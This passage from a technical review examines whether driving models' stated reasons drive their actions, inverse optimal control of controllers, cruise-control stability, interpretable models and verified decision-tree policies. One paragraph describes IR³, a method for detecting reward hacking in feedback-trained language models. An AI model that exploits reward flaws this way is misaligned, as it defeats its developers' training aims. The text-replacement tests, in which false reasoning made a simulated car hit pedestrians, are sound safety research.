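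Alpamayo's score may be too harsh, because a car that nudges right to pass a truck and then returns to its lane can end up exactly where it would have been anyway. Following a curve can also look like a lane change in raw coordinates, as Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) point out in *Drive the Thoughts*, which presents a monitor that compares text with path while the car drives. When people compared text and path by eye, 74 of 100 paths from Alpamayo 1.5 matched the stated manoeuvre, although that sample included speed decisions and left out texts that were wrong about the scene.

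Some of the mismatches are real, however. Manalu and colleagues also used image-editing software to remove the object given in a model's stated reason, then ran the model again. The new texts never mentioned the missing object, so the reasoning does depend on the camera images. But the path didn't always match the new text. In one scene, Alpamayo 1.5's original text described a nudge to the right because of a stopped truck. With the truck removed, the new text described a nudge to the left because of another vehicle, but the path stayed almost the same.

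### Braking for a car that isn't there

The evidence for a strong influence comes from *VLADriveBench*, in which Nguyen, Guo and colleagues at Uber (2026) tested ORION and the two Alpamayo models in the driving simulator CARLA. They first checked how often each model's stated intention to speed up, hold its speed or slow down matched what it did. When a crossing pedestrian was less than 10 metres away, ORION's text and action agreed 92% of the time, compared with 47% for Alpamayo 1.5. Alpamayo tended to slow down early and then keep writing that it should slow down when it was already crawling.

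They then replaced the models' texts, and the ranking reversed. On an empty street, they made Alpamayo 1.5 plan with a sentence telling it to stop for a stationary car in its lane. The car travelled 2.1 metres less than in normal runs after 2 seconds, 10.2 metres less after 4 seconds, and 20.1 metres less (about a third of the route) after 5.9 seconds. With a sentence about a pedestrian, it travelled 14.9 metres less. Putting the model's own text back in by the same method made no significant difference, so the method didn't cause the braking.

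Text could also get the car moving. On a second empty road, Alpamayo 1.5 kept getting stuck while its text mentioned speed bumps and animals that didn't exist, and it didn't finish any of its four attempts. With a sentence telling it to accelerate, it finished all four.

ORION's driving also changed with its text, but in ways unrelated to the meaning. When its text called for a stop because of a pedestrian, an animal or a red light, it drove faster, averaging over 8 m/s instead of 6.45 m/s. Nguyen and colleagues then took a text that ORION had written while braking and used it throughout the drive. This text shortened the path predicted for the next 3 seconds by 0.44 metres on average, even though it described a clear road and recommended keeping the same speed. The same words in random order shortened the path by 0.43 metres, and the word "depicts", repeated to the same length, shortened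 it by 0.85 metres.

ORION's text changes the path, but its content has no effect or the wrong effect. Nguyen and colleagues therefore aren't quite right to call the text epiphenomenal, meaning that it accompanies the action without causing it. An experimenter who only deleted the text and saw the path change might wrongly conclude that the model acts on its stated reasons.

In the most worrying trials, Nguyen and colleagues put a pedestrian or a stopped car on the simulated road and gave Alpamayo 1.5 false text saying that the road was clear. The model always stopped when it used its own text, but with the false text it hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and a pedestrian in the middle of the lane in three out of four. It still stopped for the car every time. They interpret this to mean that the text can override what the cameras show if the obstacle is visually small, but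 not if it fills the lane. Four trials per case is a small sample, but it is enough to show the danger.

Nguyen and colleagues see a trade-off. Text that determines the car's path is a better explanation of it, but a mistake in that text can kill someone. In their view, mistakes are harmless when the text has no effect on the path, but the text is then worthless as an explanation. Calling it worthless goes too far, because text can be accurate without affecting the path. For example, a log of which safety rule stopped the car explains the stop, although editing the log would not make the car move.

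### A junction where the text did nothing

Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) got a third result in *CausalDriveBench*, a benchmark that mainly tests whether driving models understand cause and effect in traffic. They ran a small experiment with replaced texts on one real scene, in which a car accelerates straight through a green light. They gave each of four models five texts calling for very different behaviour: caution because of a pedestrian, an emergency stop because the light had turned red, hard acceleration, a left turn and a right turn. A model that acts on its text should produce five clearly different paths.

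Alpamayo 1.5 produced practically the same path whichever text it was given, even when the researchers hid the camera images, the record of the car's recent motion, or both. OpenREAD, another driving VLA, also produced practically the same path for every text as long as it had the images. Hiding the images made its paths start to spread out, and hiding the motion record as well made them spread out much more. The other two models were general-purpose, and their paths made no sense without images.

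Chembu and colleagues conclude that the text has no effect whenever images or motion history are available. Their results don't fully support this, because the text had some effect on OpenREAD when the model had motion history but no images. The text had no effect on Alpamayo 1.5 under any condition, a finding broader than their summary.

The benchmark's other results are some evidence that language and driving are separate skills in these models. Across 13 models, the number of correct answers had almost no correlation with path accuracy. When a question changed the situation, such as by supposing the light had been red, ORION's path stayed essentially the same in 98.7% of cases and Alpamayo 1.5's in 34%. However, these questions test whether a model can plan for a hypothetical scene, which is harder than acting on a reason it has just written.

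### Weak, strong or absent?

Much of the disagreement comes from what each study measured. The 20.1 metres that Nguyen and colleagues called a strong effect built up over a whole drive, in which the model planned repeatedly with the same false text and started each plan from the lower speed that earlier plans had produced. In a single plan, the sentence about the stationary car shortened the distance predicted for the next 2 seconds by only 0.39 metres. Manalu and colleagues also looked at single plans. Their edits moved the path by 0.48 to 0.64 metres on average, which they called weak after comparing it with the effect of blind cameras. The single-plan shifts in the two studies are similar in size, though they aren't strictly comparable because the time spans and roads differed.

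The effect in a single plan is small, which may also explain part of the third result. Chembu and colleagues judged the text's effect by looking at plotted paths, using verdicts such as "no effect" and "some effect". At 8.5 m/s, the top speed in Nguyen's simulations, a car covers 17 metres in 2 seconds, so a change of 0.39 metres is about 2% of the distance and would be hard to see on a plot.

The type of manoeuvre also matters. A car on an empty road can slow down almost anywhere, but it can only move sideways where there is room, and the images show where that is. So a text about braking may be able to change the path more than a text about steering. Alpamayo 1.5 could easily respond to "stop" while "left" and "right" have almost no effect on its path, in which case both Nguyen's and Manalu's results would be correct.

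The images probably also affect how much the text influences the car. NVIDIA trained Alpamayo on real roads, and Nguyen and colleagues accept that the model is likely to process simulated images less well and rely more on its text. They therefore treat the sizes of their effects as upper limits, but they still expect braking texts to slow the car and acceleration texts to speed it up on real roads. Their obstacle trials are consistent with the images having this effect, since the text lost its influence when a stopped car filled the view.

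If the text matters more when the images provide less, it should have mattered most when Chembu and colleagues hid the images altogether, yet for Alpamayo 1.5 it didn't matter at all. Perhaps their replacement texts never reached the action head in a usable form. OpenREAD's paths spread out, which shows that the texts influenced the model, but there was no such sign with Alpamayo under any condition. Manalu and colleagues found that the text's content had an effect across 349 real driving events, which is much better evidence than one scene, so Alpamayo 1.5's text is more likely to have some influence on its path.

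It is less clear how much the stated reason influences the car over a whole drive on real roads, because nobody has combined real images with repeated planning. Nobody has separated steering from braking in the edited texts either. Yu and colleagues cite a study by Priyadershi and Frtunikj, who disturbed the sensor inputs of Alpamayo R1 and found that its path deviated 5.3 times as much when its stated reason changed as when it didn't. But a disturbance big enough to change the reason may also change the path directly, so this doesn't show that the changed reason caused the deviation.

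Researchers also need to agree on what a fair test is. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey by NVIDIA researchers, proposes that changing the reasoning should change the action in a predictable way, and that changing irrelevant text should not. It adds two conditions: the edited text must be plausible for the situation, and researchers should look for a change at the same level as the text. If the text says "yield", they should mainly check whether the car yields, rather than the exact position of each point on its path. Text that says the car is stopping for another car on an empty street arguably fails the first condition, because it contradicts everything the cameras show. Measuring the result of a changed decision only in metres fails the second. By these standards, none of the three studies has settled whether the stated reason determines how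 the car moves.

### Does training for better driving improve the reasons?

After a driving VLA learns from recorded examples, developers often train it further with reinforcement learning, in which it tries many responses and is rewarded for good ones. The reward usually depends on how closely the model's path matches the one a human driver took. One might hope that this training also improves the model's stated reasons.

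Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, examined this first with Alpamayo. For 200 scenes, an annotator compared the model's texts from before and after reinforcement learning and judged whether they differed and whether they fitted the scene. The paths often improved even where the text stayed the same or got worse. Steering improved most reliably where the text also improved, so the two are not completely unrelated, but the researchers call the link inconclusive.

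They then trained a planner of their own in several ways, and split each of its outputs into a description of the scene, a justification, a decision and a path. An output counted as consistent only if it passed five checks:

- The description fits the images.
- The justification follows from the description.
- The decision follows from the justification.
- The path carries out the decision.
- The path also fits the justification.

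Before reinforcement learning, 27.7% of the outputs passed all five checks. After training with a reward only for accurate paths, 43.4% did, and the average path error fell from 6.12 to 4.17 metres. Training for better driving therefore made the reasons more consistent with the driving, but most of the gain came from the path. The share of outputs in which the path carried out the decision rose from 60.1% to 73.6%, while the share in which the description fitted the images rose only from 48.0% to 51.7%. A planner that drives more sensibly will match a sensible-sounding decision more often, whether or not it uses the text.

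Foutter and colleagues next added a reward for consistency, using a second model trained to spot inconsistent steps. This raised the share of consistent outputs to 61.4%, but also slightly increased the path error, to 4.32 metres. A simpler reward for matching expert reasoning had already reached 57.5%. The comparison also favours their method, because Google's Gemini labelled the second model's training data and then judged the final results. Gemini's judgements matched those of the majority of human annotators in 87% to 95% of cases, depending on the check, but a planner trained this way may still have learned to produce outputs that Gemini in particular rates as consistent.

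They also inserted artificial hazards, such as fires and falling cyclists, into 66 scenes. Their planner recognised the hazard and responded to it for the stated reason in 7.6% of the scenes, compared with 4.6% for Alpamayo 1.5. They describe this as a 1.6-fold improvement, but it amounts to about five scenes instead of three.

Rewarding a driving model for agreement between its text and its path may have side effects. NVIDIA used such a reward to train Alpamayo 1.5, which may be why its path responds more to the content of its text than Alpamayo R1's does, although Nguyen and colleagues note that it also has a stronger language model and more training data. In Chembu and colleagues' tests, Alpamayo 1.5 correctly answered only 36.9% of the questions about cause and effect, compared with 70.6% for a general-purpose model from the family it builds on. Chembu and colleagues suspect that the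 reward favours explanations of ordinary driving and penalises correct reasoning about unusual situations. This remains a hypothesis because they compared three reward designs without retraining any of the models.

Even perfect consistency would not prove that the reasons are faithful because, as Foutter and colleagues acknowledge, a model could pass all five checks and still compute its path without using the text. *Neuro-Symbolic Drive* (2026) addresses the problem earlier, by changing the reasons a model learns from. A rule-based planner produces each training path and records the constraints, safety checks and scores that led to it, and a program turns this record into the reasoning text. The texts are therefore faithful to the planner. But the VLA trained on them is a different system, and it could learn to imitate the texts and the paths separately. Researchers would have to edit its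 reasons to find out whether it had.

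## How is a mathematical explanation of a controller computed?

Most controllers don't write down reasons, and the driving models that do may not act on them. An analyst can instead record what a controller does in many situations and fit a formula to the recordings. In ordinary optimal control, an engineer decides how heavily to penalise errors and effort, then computes the controller that minimises the total penalty, called the cost. In *inverse optimal control*, the analyst starts from the controller's behaviour and looks for the costs that it acts as if it were minimising.

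Porcari and colleagues use this method to explain controllers whose inner workings are unknown. Their examples have two variables, but one is enough to show how the method works.

### A worked example with one variable

Suppose a car should hold a certain position behind a truck, and x(k) is its distance from that position in metres at step k. At each step, the controller shifts the car by u(k):

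x(k+1) = x(k) + u(k)

The recordings show that the controller always corrects a fixed fraction K of the error, so u = −Kx. The proposed explanation is that it minimises the sum, over all future steps, of

Qx² + Ru²

Q is the weight on error and R is the weight on effort. The analyst sets R to 1 and finds the Q that makes K the best possible choice.

Let Px² be the lowest total cost that any controller could achieve from error x. The present error costs Qx², whatever the controller does. It then has to choose u to minimise u² + P(x + u)², which is the cost of the correction plus the cost of the error that remains. The best choice is u = −Px/(1 + P), so K = P/(1 + P), or equivalently P = K/(1 − K). With that choice, the correction and the remaining error together cost Kx². The total is therefore P = Q + K, and

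Q = K/(1 − K) − K = K²/(1 − K)

A controller with K = 0.5 has an implied error weight of 0.5, and one with K = 0.9 has an implied error weight of 8.1. Relative to effort, the second controller weights errors about 16 times as heavily as the first. If the car starts 8 metres off, the first controller reduces the error to 4, 2 and then 1 metre in three steps, while the second reduces it to 0.8 metres in one.

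Suppose someone tests the first explanation and measures errors of 8, 4 and 2.6 metres. The first step removed half of the error and the second removed only 35% of what remained, so no fixed K fits. The explanation is false unless the last measurement was wrong by 0.6 metres. The statement "The controller is fairly cautious", however, is compatible with these measurements, with the predicted 8, 4, 2, and even with 8, 7, 6.

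### From recordings to weights

With more variables, x becomes a list of numbers called the state, such as a position and a speed, and u a list of control inputs. Q and R become tables of weights, or matrices. Porcari and colleagues proceed in three steps:

1. They choose a situation to explain and record M runs of the controller near it, each N steps long.
2. They describe the machine near that situation by a linear model, x(k+1) = Ax(k) + Bu(k). The matrix A describes how the state develops without any input, and B how the inputs change it. If A and B are unknown, the analyst can estimate them from the recordings.
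3. They search for the Q and R whose optimal controller comes closest to the recorded runs.

The cost in the third step is

x(N)ᵀSx(N) + Σ [x(k)ᵀQx(k) + u(k)ᵀRu(k)], summed from k = 1 to N − 1.

The superscript ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row, so each product is a single number. The diagonal entries of Q weight each error separately, and the other entries weight errors that occur together. S, which Porcari and colleagues set to zero, is an extra weight on the final state. The penalty on errors can't be negative, and the penalty on any nonzero input must be positive.

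For any candidate Q and R, a standard set of equations gives the path that an optimal controller would take:

- u(k) = −R⁻¹Bᵀλ(k+1)
- λ(k) = Aᵀλ(k+1) + Qx(k), with λ(N) = 0

The quantity λ(k) measures how steeply the remaining cost rises with the state at step k. The controller pushes the state in the direction that lowers this cost, and it pushes harder when R, the weight on effort, is smaller. A computer then adjusts Q and R to minimize the squared distance between the calculated and recorded states, averaged over the runs.

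In Porcari and colleagues' two-step scheme, the linear model is the simpler model, and the calculation that computes Q and R from it is the *interpretability function*. An analyst could apply a different function to the same model, such as one that computes how fast disturbances die out. LIME, a common method for explaining single predictions, also fits a linear model but reports its coefficients directly.

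### When the recovered weights are not the real ones

Porcari and colleagues tested the method on simulated controllers whose weights they had set themselves. These were model predictive controllers, which plan T steps ahead, carry out only the first action, and then plan again. The first one controlled a linear system with two variables. The researchers recorded 30 runs of 30 steps, once with a prediction horizon of T = 10 and once with T = 5:

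| | First variable | Second variable | Off-diagonal entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmed error weights | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Recovered, T = 10 | 0.265 | 0.112 | 0.015 |
| Recovered, T = 5 | 0.014 | 0.041 | −0.020 |

The recovered effort weights stayed close to the programmed value of 1. The error weights were also roughly right with the longer horizon, but with the shorter one they were far too small, and the second variable wrongly appeared to matter more than the first.

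The one-variable car shows why the weights shrink. Suppose its programmed error weight is 0.5, but it plans only one step ahead. It minimises u² + 0.5(x + u)², which gives K = 1/3. The formula K²/(1 − K), which assumes a controller that takes the whole future into account, then gives an error weight of only 0.17. With a horizon of two steps the implied weight is 0.38, and with three it is 0.47. An error left uncorrected now also adds to the sum being minimised at later steps, and a controller with a short horizon leaves out most of those later terms.

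Porcari and colleagues put the recovered weights and the programmed weights in turn into a controller without the short horizon. For T = 5, the recovered weights reproduced the original controller's path better. They therefore predict well what that controller will do, but are a poor guide to how it was programmed. In Jacovi and Goldberg's terms, the recovered weights have high fidelity but are not faithful.

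The second example was a pendulum that a motor holds at a chosen angle. The controller had an error weight of 1,000 for angle, 100 for speed and an effort weight of 1, and it planned five steps (a tenth of a second) ahead. Because a pendulum is nonlinear, Porcari and colleagues fitted one linear model near the upright position and another near the horizontal. With the effort weight fixed at 1, they recovered these error weights:

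| | Angle | Speed | Off-diagonal entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upright | 11.7 | 28.3 | 18.2 |
| Horizontal | 12.9 | 19.2 | 12.4 |

The researchers conclude that the weights are larger in the upright position, so the controller penalises effort less there. They find this physically sensible because holding a pendulum horizontal takes more force. But the weight on angle is slightly smaller in the upright position. Both weights are larger there only in a second version, in which the researchers forced the off-diagonal entries to be zero, and that version matched the recorded upright runs less well. The programmed weights were the same at both angles, so the difference comes from how one controller with a short horizon interacts with the pendulum at each angle, not from a change of priorities.

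The off-diagonal entries are informative, however, because in the upright position the three numbers combine almost exactly into a single term, 11.7 × (angle + 1.56 × speed)². This term is zero, for example, when the pendulum is 0.2 radians from upright and swinging back at about 0.13 radians per second. The controller acts as if its target were a smooth return at a certain pace, which would be hard to guess from the programmed weights.

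### A test on commercial cars

Porcari and colleagues knew what was inside their controllers. Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019), in *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*, studied seven car models whose software they could not see. Adaptive cruise control keeps a car at a distance from the one in front. The researchers recorded more than 1,200 miles of driving and fitted a model with five parameters to each car, at both its shortest and its longest following setting:

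acceleration = k₁(s − η − t_h·v) + k₂(v_lead − v)

Here s is the gap to the car in front, v is the car's own speed, and v_lead is the speed of the car in front. The parameter t_h is the time gap the system aims for, η is the distance it would leave at a standstill, and k₁ and k₂ are the strengths of its two reactions. The fifth parameter is a delay in measuring s and v_lead.

This is a reduced model too, but Gunter and colleagues did not read costs from it. They wanted to know whether a line of such cars is *string stable*, meaning that a slowdown at the front gets smaller as it passes down the line. If one ignores the delay, the condition is short, and *A unified dynamical modeling framework for cruise control and adaptive cruise control* (2026) uses it to classify commercial systems as unstable:

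k₂t_h + ½k₁t_h² ≥ 1

For the first car at its shortest setting, k₁ = 0.052, k₂ = 0.338 and t_h = 0.82 seconds, so the left side is only 0.29. The highest value among the 14 fitted models is about 0.45. Gunter and colleagues included the delay in their analysis and found all 14 models unstable.

They then drove seven cars of the first type in a line behind a lead car that slowed by 6 mph. The fitted model predicted that the slowdown would grow to 21 mph by the last car. On the road it grew to 25 mph, and the last car became so slow that its cruise control switched off, which the model had not predicted. *Understanding Collective Stability of ACC Systems* (Korbmacher, Khound and Tordeux, 2025) still describes commercial systems as string unstable. It attributes this to manufacturers' preference for comfort and smooth driving, which makes the systems slow to respond.

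A possible remedy is to change the first car's time gap. With the same two reaction strengths, the car would meet the stability condition at a gap of about 2.5 seconds, or somewhat more once the delay is included.

### Why recover costs at all?

In the one-variable example, K = 0.5 already predicts everything the controller does. Converting it into an error weight becomes useful when somebody changes the controller. Suppose a controller with a long horizon has an error weight of 0.5, and an engineer cuts the horizon to one step. The cost function predicts that K will fall to 1/3 and that the car will go from 8 metres to 5.3, whereas the fitted K still predicts 4.

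*Characterizing Identifiability and Generalization for Inverse Receding-Horizon Linear-Quadratic Regulator Problems* (Jin, Li and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) tested this on a simulated system with two state variables. The researchers recorded eight actions of a controller that planned 10 steps ahead, and inferred its costs with a method that accounts for the constant replanning. Then they predicted its actions in 1,000 new states at shorter horizons. At horizons of four and two steps, the average errors were 0.16 and 0.38 for this method, 0.33 and 0.79 for a method that inferred costs but treated the recording as a single plan, and 0.70 and 1.86 for a rule fitted directly to the actions. With noise added to the recorded actions, the two cost-based methods became almost equally good, and both still clearly beat the fitted rule.

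Jin and colleagues' method would also avoid the misleading weights that Porcari and colleagues found for T = 5, but it requires the horizon and the matrices A and B. An analyst with a sealed controller may not know the horizon, and a neural network may not have one.

Costs also help with retuning. An engineer who wants the controller with K = 0.5 to behave like the one with K = 0.9 can raise the error weight from 0.5 to 8.1, or cut the effort weight from 1 to about 0.06. Both changes have the same effect because only the ratio of the weights matters. Doubling all the weights doubles the cost of every possible action, so the best action stays the same. For this reason, Porcari and colleagues fixed the effort weight at 1 for the pendulum. The error weights of two controllers can be compared only if the analyst has fixed the scale the same way for both.

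### What a good fit leaves open

Fixing the scale often isn't enough to determine the costs. Jin and colleagues point out that a linear rule with n state variables and m inputs consists of only m × n numbers, so it can't determine more than m × n unknown weights. Their test system had two state variables and one input, so its rule consisted of two numbers, while Q contains three. Infinitely many versions of Q would therefore have produced the same recording. The one they recovered predicted well, even though it differed from the true Q by about a tenth of its size.

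Sometimes no cost function fits a controller. A one-variable controller with K = 1.2 overshoots, taking the car from 8 metres to −1.6 and then to 0.32. It works, but the formula gives an error weight of −7.2, which would reward errors. *Data-Driven Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Linear Systems with Model Uncertainty* (Nguyen and Dao, 2026) proves the general point with a two-variable system that settles under a controller no standard cost function can explain. Porcari and colleagues call the conditions under which their kind of explanation exists "quite general", so this limit deserves more attention than they give it.

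Nguyen and Dao address this by adding a term to the cost that multiplies state and input together. They show that every controller that stabilises the system then minimises some cost. This is convenient for design but bad for explanation, because a cost can fit the controller perfectly while only restating its rule. For example, the controller u = −0.5x minimises the cost (u + 0.5x)², which is zero when the controller follows its own rule and positive otherwise.

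Similarly, the measurements 8, 4 and 2.6, which refuted the explanation with a fixed K, fit a controller that plans for exactly two steps, with an error weight of 0.65 after the first and about 0.54 after the second. Its best plan from 8 metres is 4 followed by 2.6. An analyst who is free to change the form of the cost after seeing the data can nearly always maintain that the controller minimises something. So it matters that the analyst chooses the form first and then tests the result on new recordings.

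A controller may contain no cost function even if the fit passes such a test. A mechanical linkage that always corrected half of the error would have an implied error weight of 0.5, although it computes nothing. Researchers would have to look inside a neural network to find out whether it represents costs.

### How far a local fit reaches

Jin and colleagues also work out where predictions are safe if the controller is linear. All costs that reproduce the recorded actions predict the same action in any state on the line or plane through the recorded states, however far from them it is. Away from that line or plane, the possible error grows in proportion to the distance from it. For example, if a car is recorded only at 20 m/s, the recordings can cover all distances to the truck, but they don't determine what the car will do at 10 m/s. Even a few recordings at another speed would help more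 than any number at 20 m/s.

This guarantee doesn't hold for nonlinear controllers. Suppose the one-variable controller follows u = −0.5x but can't shift the car by more than 3 metres per step. An analyst who only had data for errors of up to 6 metres would find that K = 0.5 fits perfectly. But if the car starts with an error of 8 metres, the fitted rule predicts that the error will fall to 4 metres, when it only falls to 5. Brakes, motors and steering all have such limits, and the limits matter most in emergencies, which also have the fewest recordings.

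### Nonlinear and learned systems

*Consistent inverse optimal control for infinite time-horizon discounted nonlinear systems* (Wang, Ringh and Zhang, 2026) presents a method that does not require the linear model. It describes behaviour by how often the system visits each combination of state and action, which turns the search for the cost function into a problem without misleading local solutions. In one test, a simulated controller heated an object that lost heat in a nonlinear way. With 512 short, noisy recordings, the average error in the recovered weights was about 0.02, where the weight vector has length 1. Beyond a certain number of recordings, the error stopped falling because what remained came mainly from the method's polynomial approximations of the unknown functions.

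This is progress on local fits, but the test had only one state variable and two weights. Wang and colleagues also assume that the analyst knows which terms the cost contains and that the controller is optimal. Both assumptions may be false for a learned controller.

Researchers in machine learning call the task *inverse reinforcement learning* and usually speak of rewards instead of costs. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes it as inherently ill-posed because several rewards can lead to the same best behaviour. The recovered reward is also often a neural network, which itself needs explaining. In *GRACE*, Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2025) avoid using a neural network as the reward by having a language model write candidate rewards as program code, which they improve by evolutionary search. They tested the method on simulated robots and phone app tasks, among others.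 People can read and check the resulting code, but it may still be only one of many rewards that fit the observed behaviour.

*IR³* (2026) applies the idea to language models that developers have trained further with human feedback. It gives a reward model one answer from the language model after this training and several from before it, and trains the reward model to identify the later answer. The reward model thereby learns what the human feedback training made more likely. The purpose is to detect reward hacking, in which a model learns to exploit a flaw in its reward. For this, it is more useful to know what behaviour the training encouraged than what reward the developers used, so the method doesn't need to recover that reward.

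## Can a readable policy replace the neural network it explains?

A rule fitted to a controller normally just describes it, and the controller still makes the decisions. If the rule works equally well, an engineer could replace the controller with it. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that nobody should use a black box for a high-stakes decision if a readable model performs equally well. A black box here is a model that is secret or too complicated for anyone to understand.

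Rudin argues that an explanation that matched a model on every input could replace it, so an explanation that people use alongside the original must differ from it somewhere. If the two agree in 90% of cases, the explanation is wrong in the other 10%, and someone who can't tell which cases those are can't rely on the explanation for any case.

The last step is too strict for an engineer who knows where a fitted rule fails, but it is fair for a defendant who sees one decision and one explanation. Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a proprietary risk score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a model to COMPAS, found that the model depended on race, and claimed that COMPAS did too. Rudin objects that age and criminal history correlate with race in the data. A fitted model could therefore use race and predict the scores well even if COMPAS did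 not use race.

Many people assume that a readable model must be less accurate. Rudin calls this a myth, at least for data made up of meaningful quantities such as age. An algorithm called CORELS produced this complete model for predicting whether someone will be arrested within two years:

- If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
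- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

On data from Broward County, Florida, this list had error rates similar to those of COMPAS, which needs more than 130 factors. If clerks mistype 1% of those factors, about 73% of forms will contain at least one mistake, since 1 − 0.99¹³⁰ ≈ 0.73.

CORELS looks for the list that minimises

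share of wrong predictions + λ × number of rules.

With λ = 0.01, an extra rule has to reduce the error by at least one percentage point. Finding the best list is computationally hard in general, but here it took less than a minute.

Rudin also gives a reason to expect such models elsewhere. Many models usually fit a limited amount of data about equally well, and a large collection of good models probably includes a simple one. This is plausible for a table of personal records, but it doesn't guarantee that a good simple model exists for a particular task. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes a rule that would require anyone who wants to use a black box for such decisions to prove first that no readable model is similarly accurate. Hardly anyone could prove that, because it means ruling out models nobody has thought of. Rudin's milder proposal, that companies report how well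 readable models did on the same task, would be much easier to follow.

### Tasks with no readable rival

Rudin's argument is much weaker where no readable model performs nearly as well as the network. Nobody has a short rule that can find a pedestrian in a camera image or write a paragraph. If a network avoids more accidents than any readable controller, insisting on readability would lead to more deaths, and Rudin's own condition would allow the network. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the complexity that made learned robot policies capable also limits how much confidence anyone can have in them.

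Rudin accepts that some high-stakes applications may need a complete black box, but reports never finding one. That experience comes from healthcare, criminal justice, energy and finance, where much of the data comes in tables. For images, Rudin points to networks that compare parts of a new picture with parts of training pictures and add up the similarities. Such a network might classify a bird as a clay-colored sparrow because its head and throat resemble those of known sparrows. Researchers made these networks by adapting black boxes, and the new networks were about as accurate as the originals. However, a neural network still computes the similarities, so a reader can see that it matched two throats but not why.

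Engineers can also split the task, so that a network turns the image into a few quantities, such as the distance to the truck, and a readable policy chooses the action from those quantities. Most readable controllers depend on this kind of split, which leaves the network's part unexplained.

### Copying a network into a decision tree

A decision tree is a series of comparisons, such as "is the gap under 2 seconds?", that ends in an action. In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) found it difficult to train good trees directly, so they trained a neural network first and copied it into a tree.

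The obvious way to copy a network, fitting a decision tree to recordings of its actions, tends to fail in a closed loop, where each action affects the next situation. Suppose the tree chooses the network's action in 99% of the recorded situations. If mistakes are independent, it has only about a 13% chance of making none over 200 steps. One mistake may take the car to within 15 metres of the truck, closer than the network ever took it. The recordings contain no such situations, so the tree's next action is little better than a guess, and the errors build up.

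An earlier method, DAgger, lets the tree drive and then labels the situations it got into with the actions the network would have taken. Bastani and colleagues' algorithm, VIPER, also takes into account how much a mistake would cost:

1. Run the current policy several times and record the states it visits. In the first round this policy is the network, and afterwards it is the latest tree.
2. Label each state with the network's action.
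3. Add these examples to those from earlier rounds.
4. Draw a training sample in which each state's chance of selection is proportional to V(s) − min Q(s, a).
5. Fit a decision tree to the sample.
6. Repeat, and at the end keep the best of the trees.

V(s) is the expected total reward if the network acts from state s onwards. Q(s, a) is the expected total if the controller takes action a first and the network acts from then on. The weight is therefore the expected reward that the worst action would lose. If V(s) is 150 points and the worst action would lower the expected total to 5, the weight is 145. If the worst action would lower it only to 149, the weight is 1, and mistakes in that state hardly matter.

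Bastani and colleagues construct an example in which a fidelity score, which counts how often a policy agrees with the best action, ranks the worse of two policies higher. That policy departs from the best action in only one state but earns nothing, while the other departs from it in almost every state and earns within one point of the maximum.

The weighting also makes the trees smaller. To get a perfect score of 21 in the Atari game Pong, VIPER needed a tree with 769 nodes (comparisons and final actions), while DAgger needed 7,967. But *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER's trees don't achieve the best possible trade-off between size and performance.

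### What the proofs covered

Bastani and colleagues wanted trees because software can check them much faster than it can check neural networks. What they proved varied a great deal from task to task:

| Task | Nodes in the tree | Tree's score | Network's score | What they proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole (balancing a pole on a moving cart) | 3 | 200 | 200 | The pole stays up for the first 10 steps |
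| Simplified Pong | 31 | 250 | 250 | The tree never loses, after a repair |
| Atari Pong | 769 | 21 | 21 | Small input changes don't alter the action at 5 tested states |
| Half-cheetah (a simulated running robot) | 9,757 | 4,014 | 4,189 | Nothing |

Without an exact model of how Atari Pong works, proving that the tree wins wasn't possible. The only available check was to calculate how far the inputs would have to change before the tree chose a different action, which took under 3 seconds per state. A specialised tool took between 12 and 649 seconds to do the same calculation for a neural network on four of the same states, and hadn't finished the fifth after an hour.

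In simplified Pong, the tree had played perfectly in tests, but the checking software found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the paddle could swing back and forth and miss the ball. The original network didn't have this fault. Bastani and colleagues examined the case by hand, found the bad action and added a node at the top of the tree to prevent it. The software then proved that the repaired tree never loses, assuming a minimum vertical speed for the ball.

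The cart-pole proof covers only ten steps and uses a simplified linear model of the physics. In *VESPA*, König, Marton and colleagues (2026) tried to verify 21 VIPER cart-pole trees over 200 steps. None passed, and for 20 of them the researchers found actual starting positions that led to failure. One tree had a nearly perfect average score and failed from only 12 of 100 million sampled positions. An ordinary test of 1,000 runs or a ten-step proof would almost certainly have missed the problem.

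König and colleagues' own verifier starts with a box that contains every permitted starting state. The tree's comparisons divide the box into pieces, each with a single action, and the verifier calculates where each piece could end up after one step. It then divides the results and repeats the calculation. Because the calculation makes the pieces slightly too large, the verifier can prove that a tree is safe but may also report a safe tree as unsafe. If a piece reaches a forbidden state, VESPA traces it back several steps and starts half of the next round's training runs from there.

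They applied this to trees trained directly rather than copied from a network, and limited to seven comparisons in a row. In one task, a weak car has to rock back and forth to escape from a valley. None of the 12 original trees provably succeeded from every starting position. After further training, 53 of 60 runs produced a tree that provably reaches the goal within 200 steps from every starting position. Without the traced-back starting points, the same procedure produced such a tree in 46 runs. The average score also rose, from 84 to 92.

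Cart-pole was harder. The average number of steps proved safe rose from 63.8 to at least 92.7, but no tree reached 200, and the average score fell from 496 to 423 out of 500. The verifier ran out of memory in 40 of 48 runs. Cart-pole has only four state variables, and verification takes more computation as the number of variables and the size of the tree grow, so this approach is far from being able to verify a policy that drives a car in traffic. It also requires a known model of the physics. Engineers who can't meet these conditions can keep the network and put a shield around it, but they then have to prove that the shield is safe.

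### Checkable by a machine, readable by a person

Software can check a tree that is too large for a person to read. Rudin cites research suggesting that people can handle about seven items at once, so the 769-node Pong tree is far too big to grasp as a whole. *Scheduling That Speaks* (2026), on programs that schedule work, limits its programs to a depth of four because people struggle with larger ones. It then uses ChatGPT to explain a program in words, which again raises the question of whether the words are faithful.

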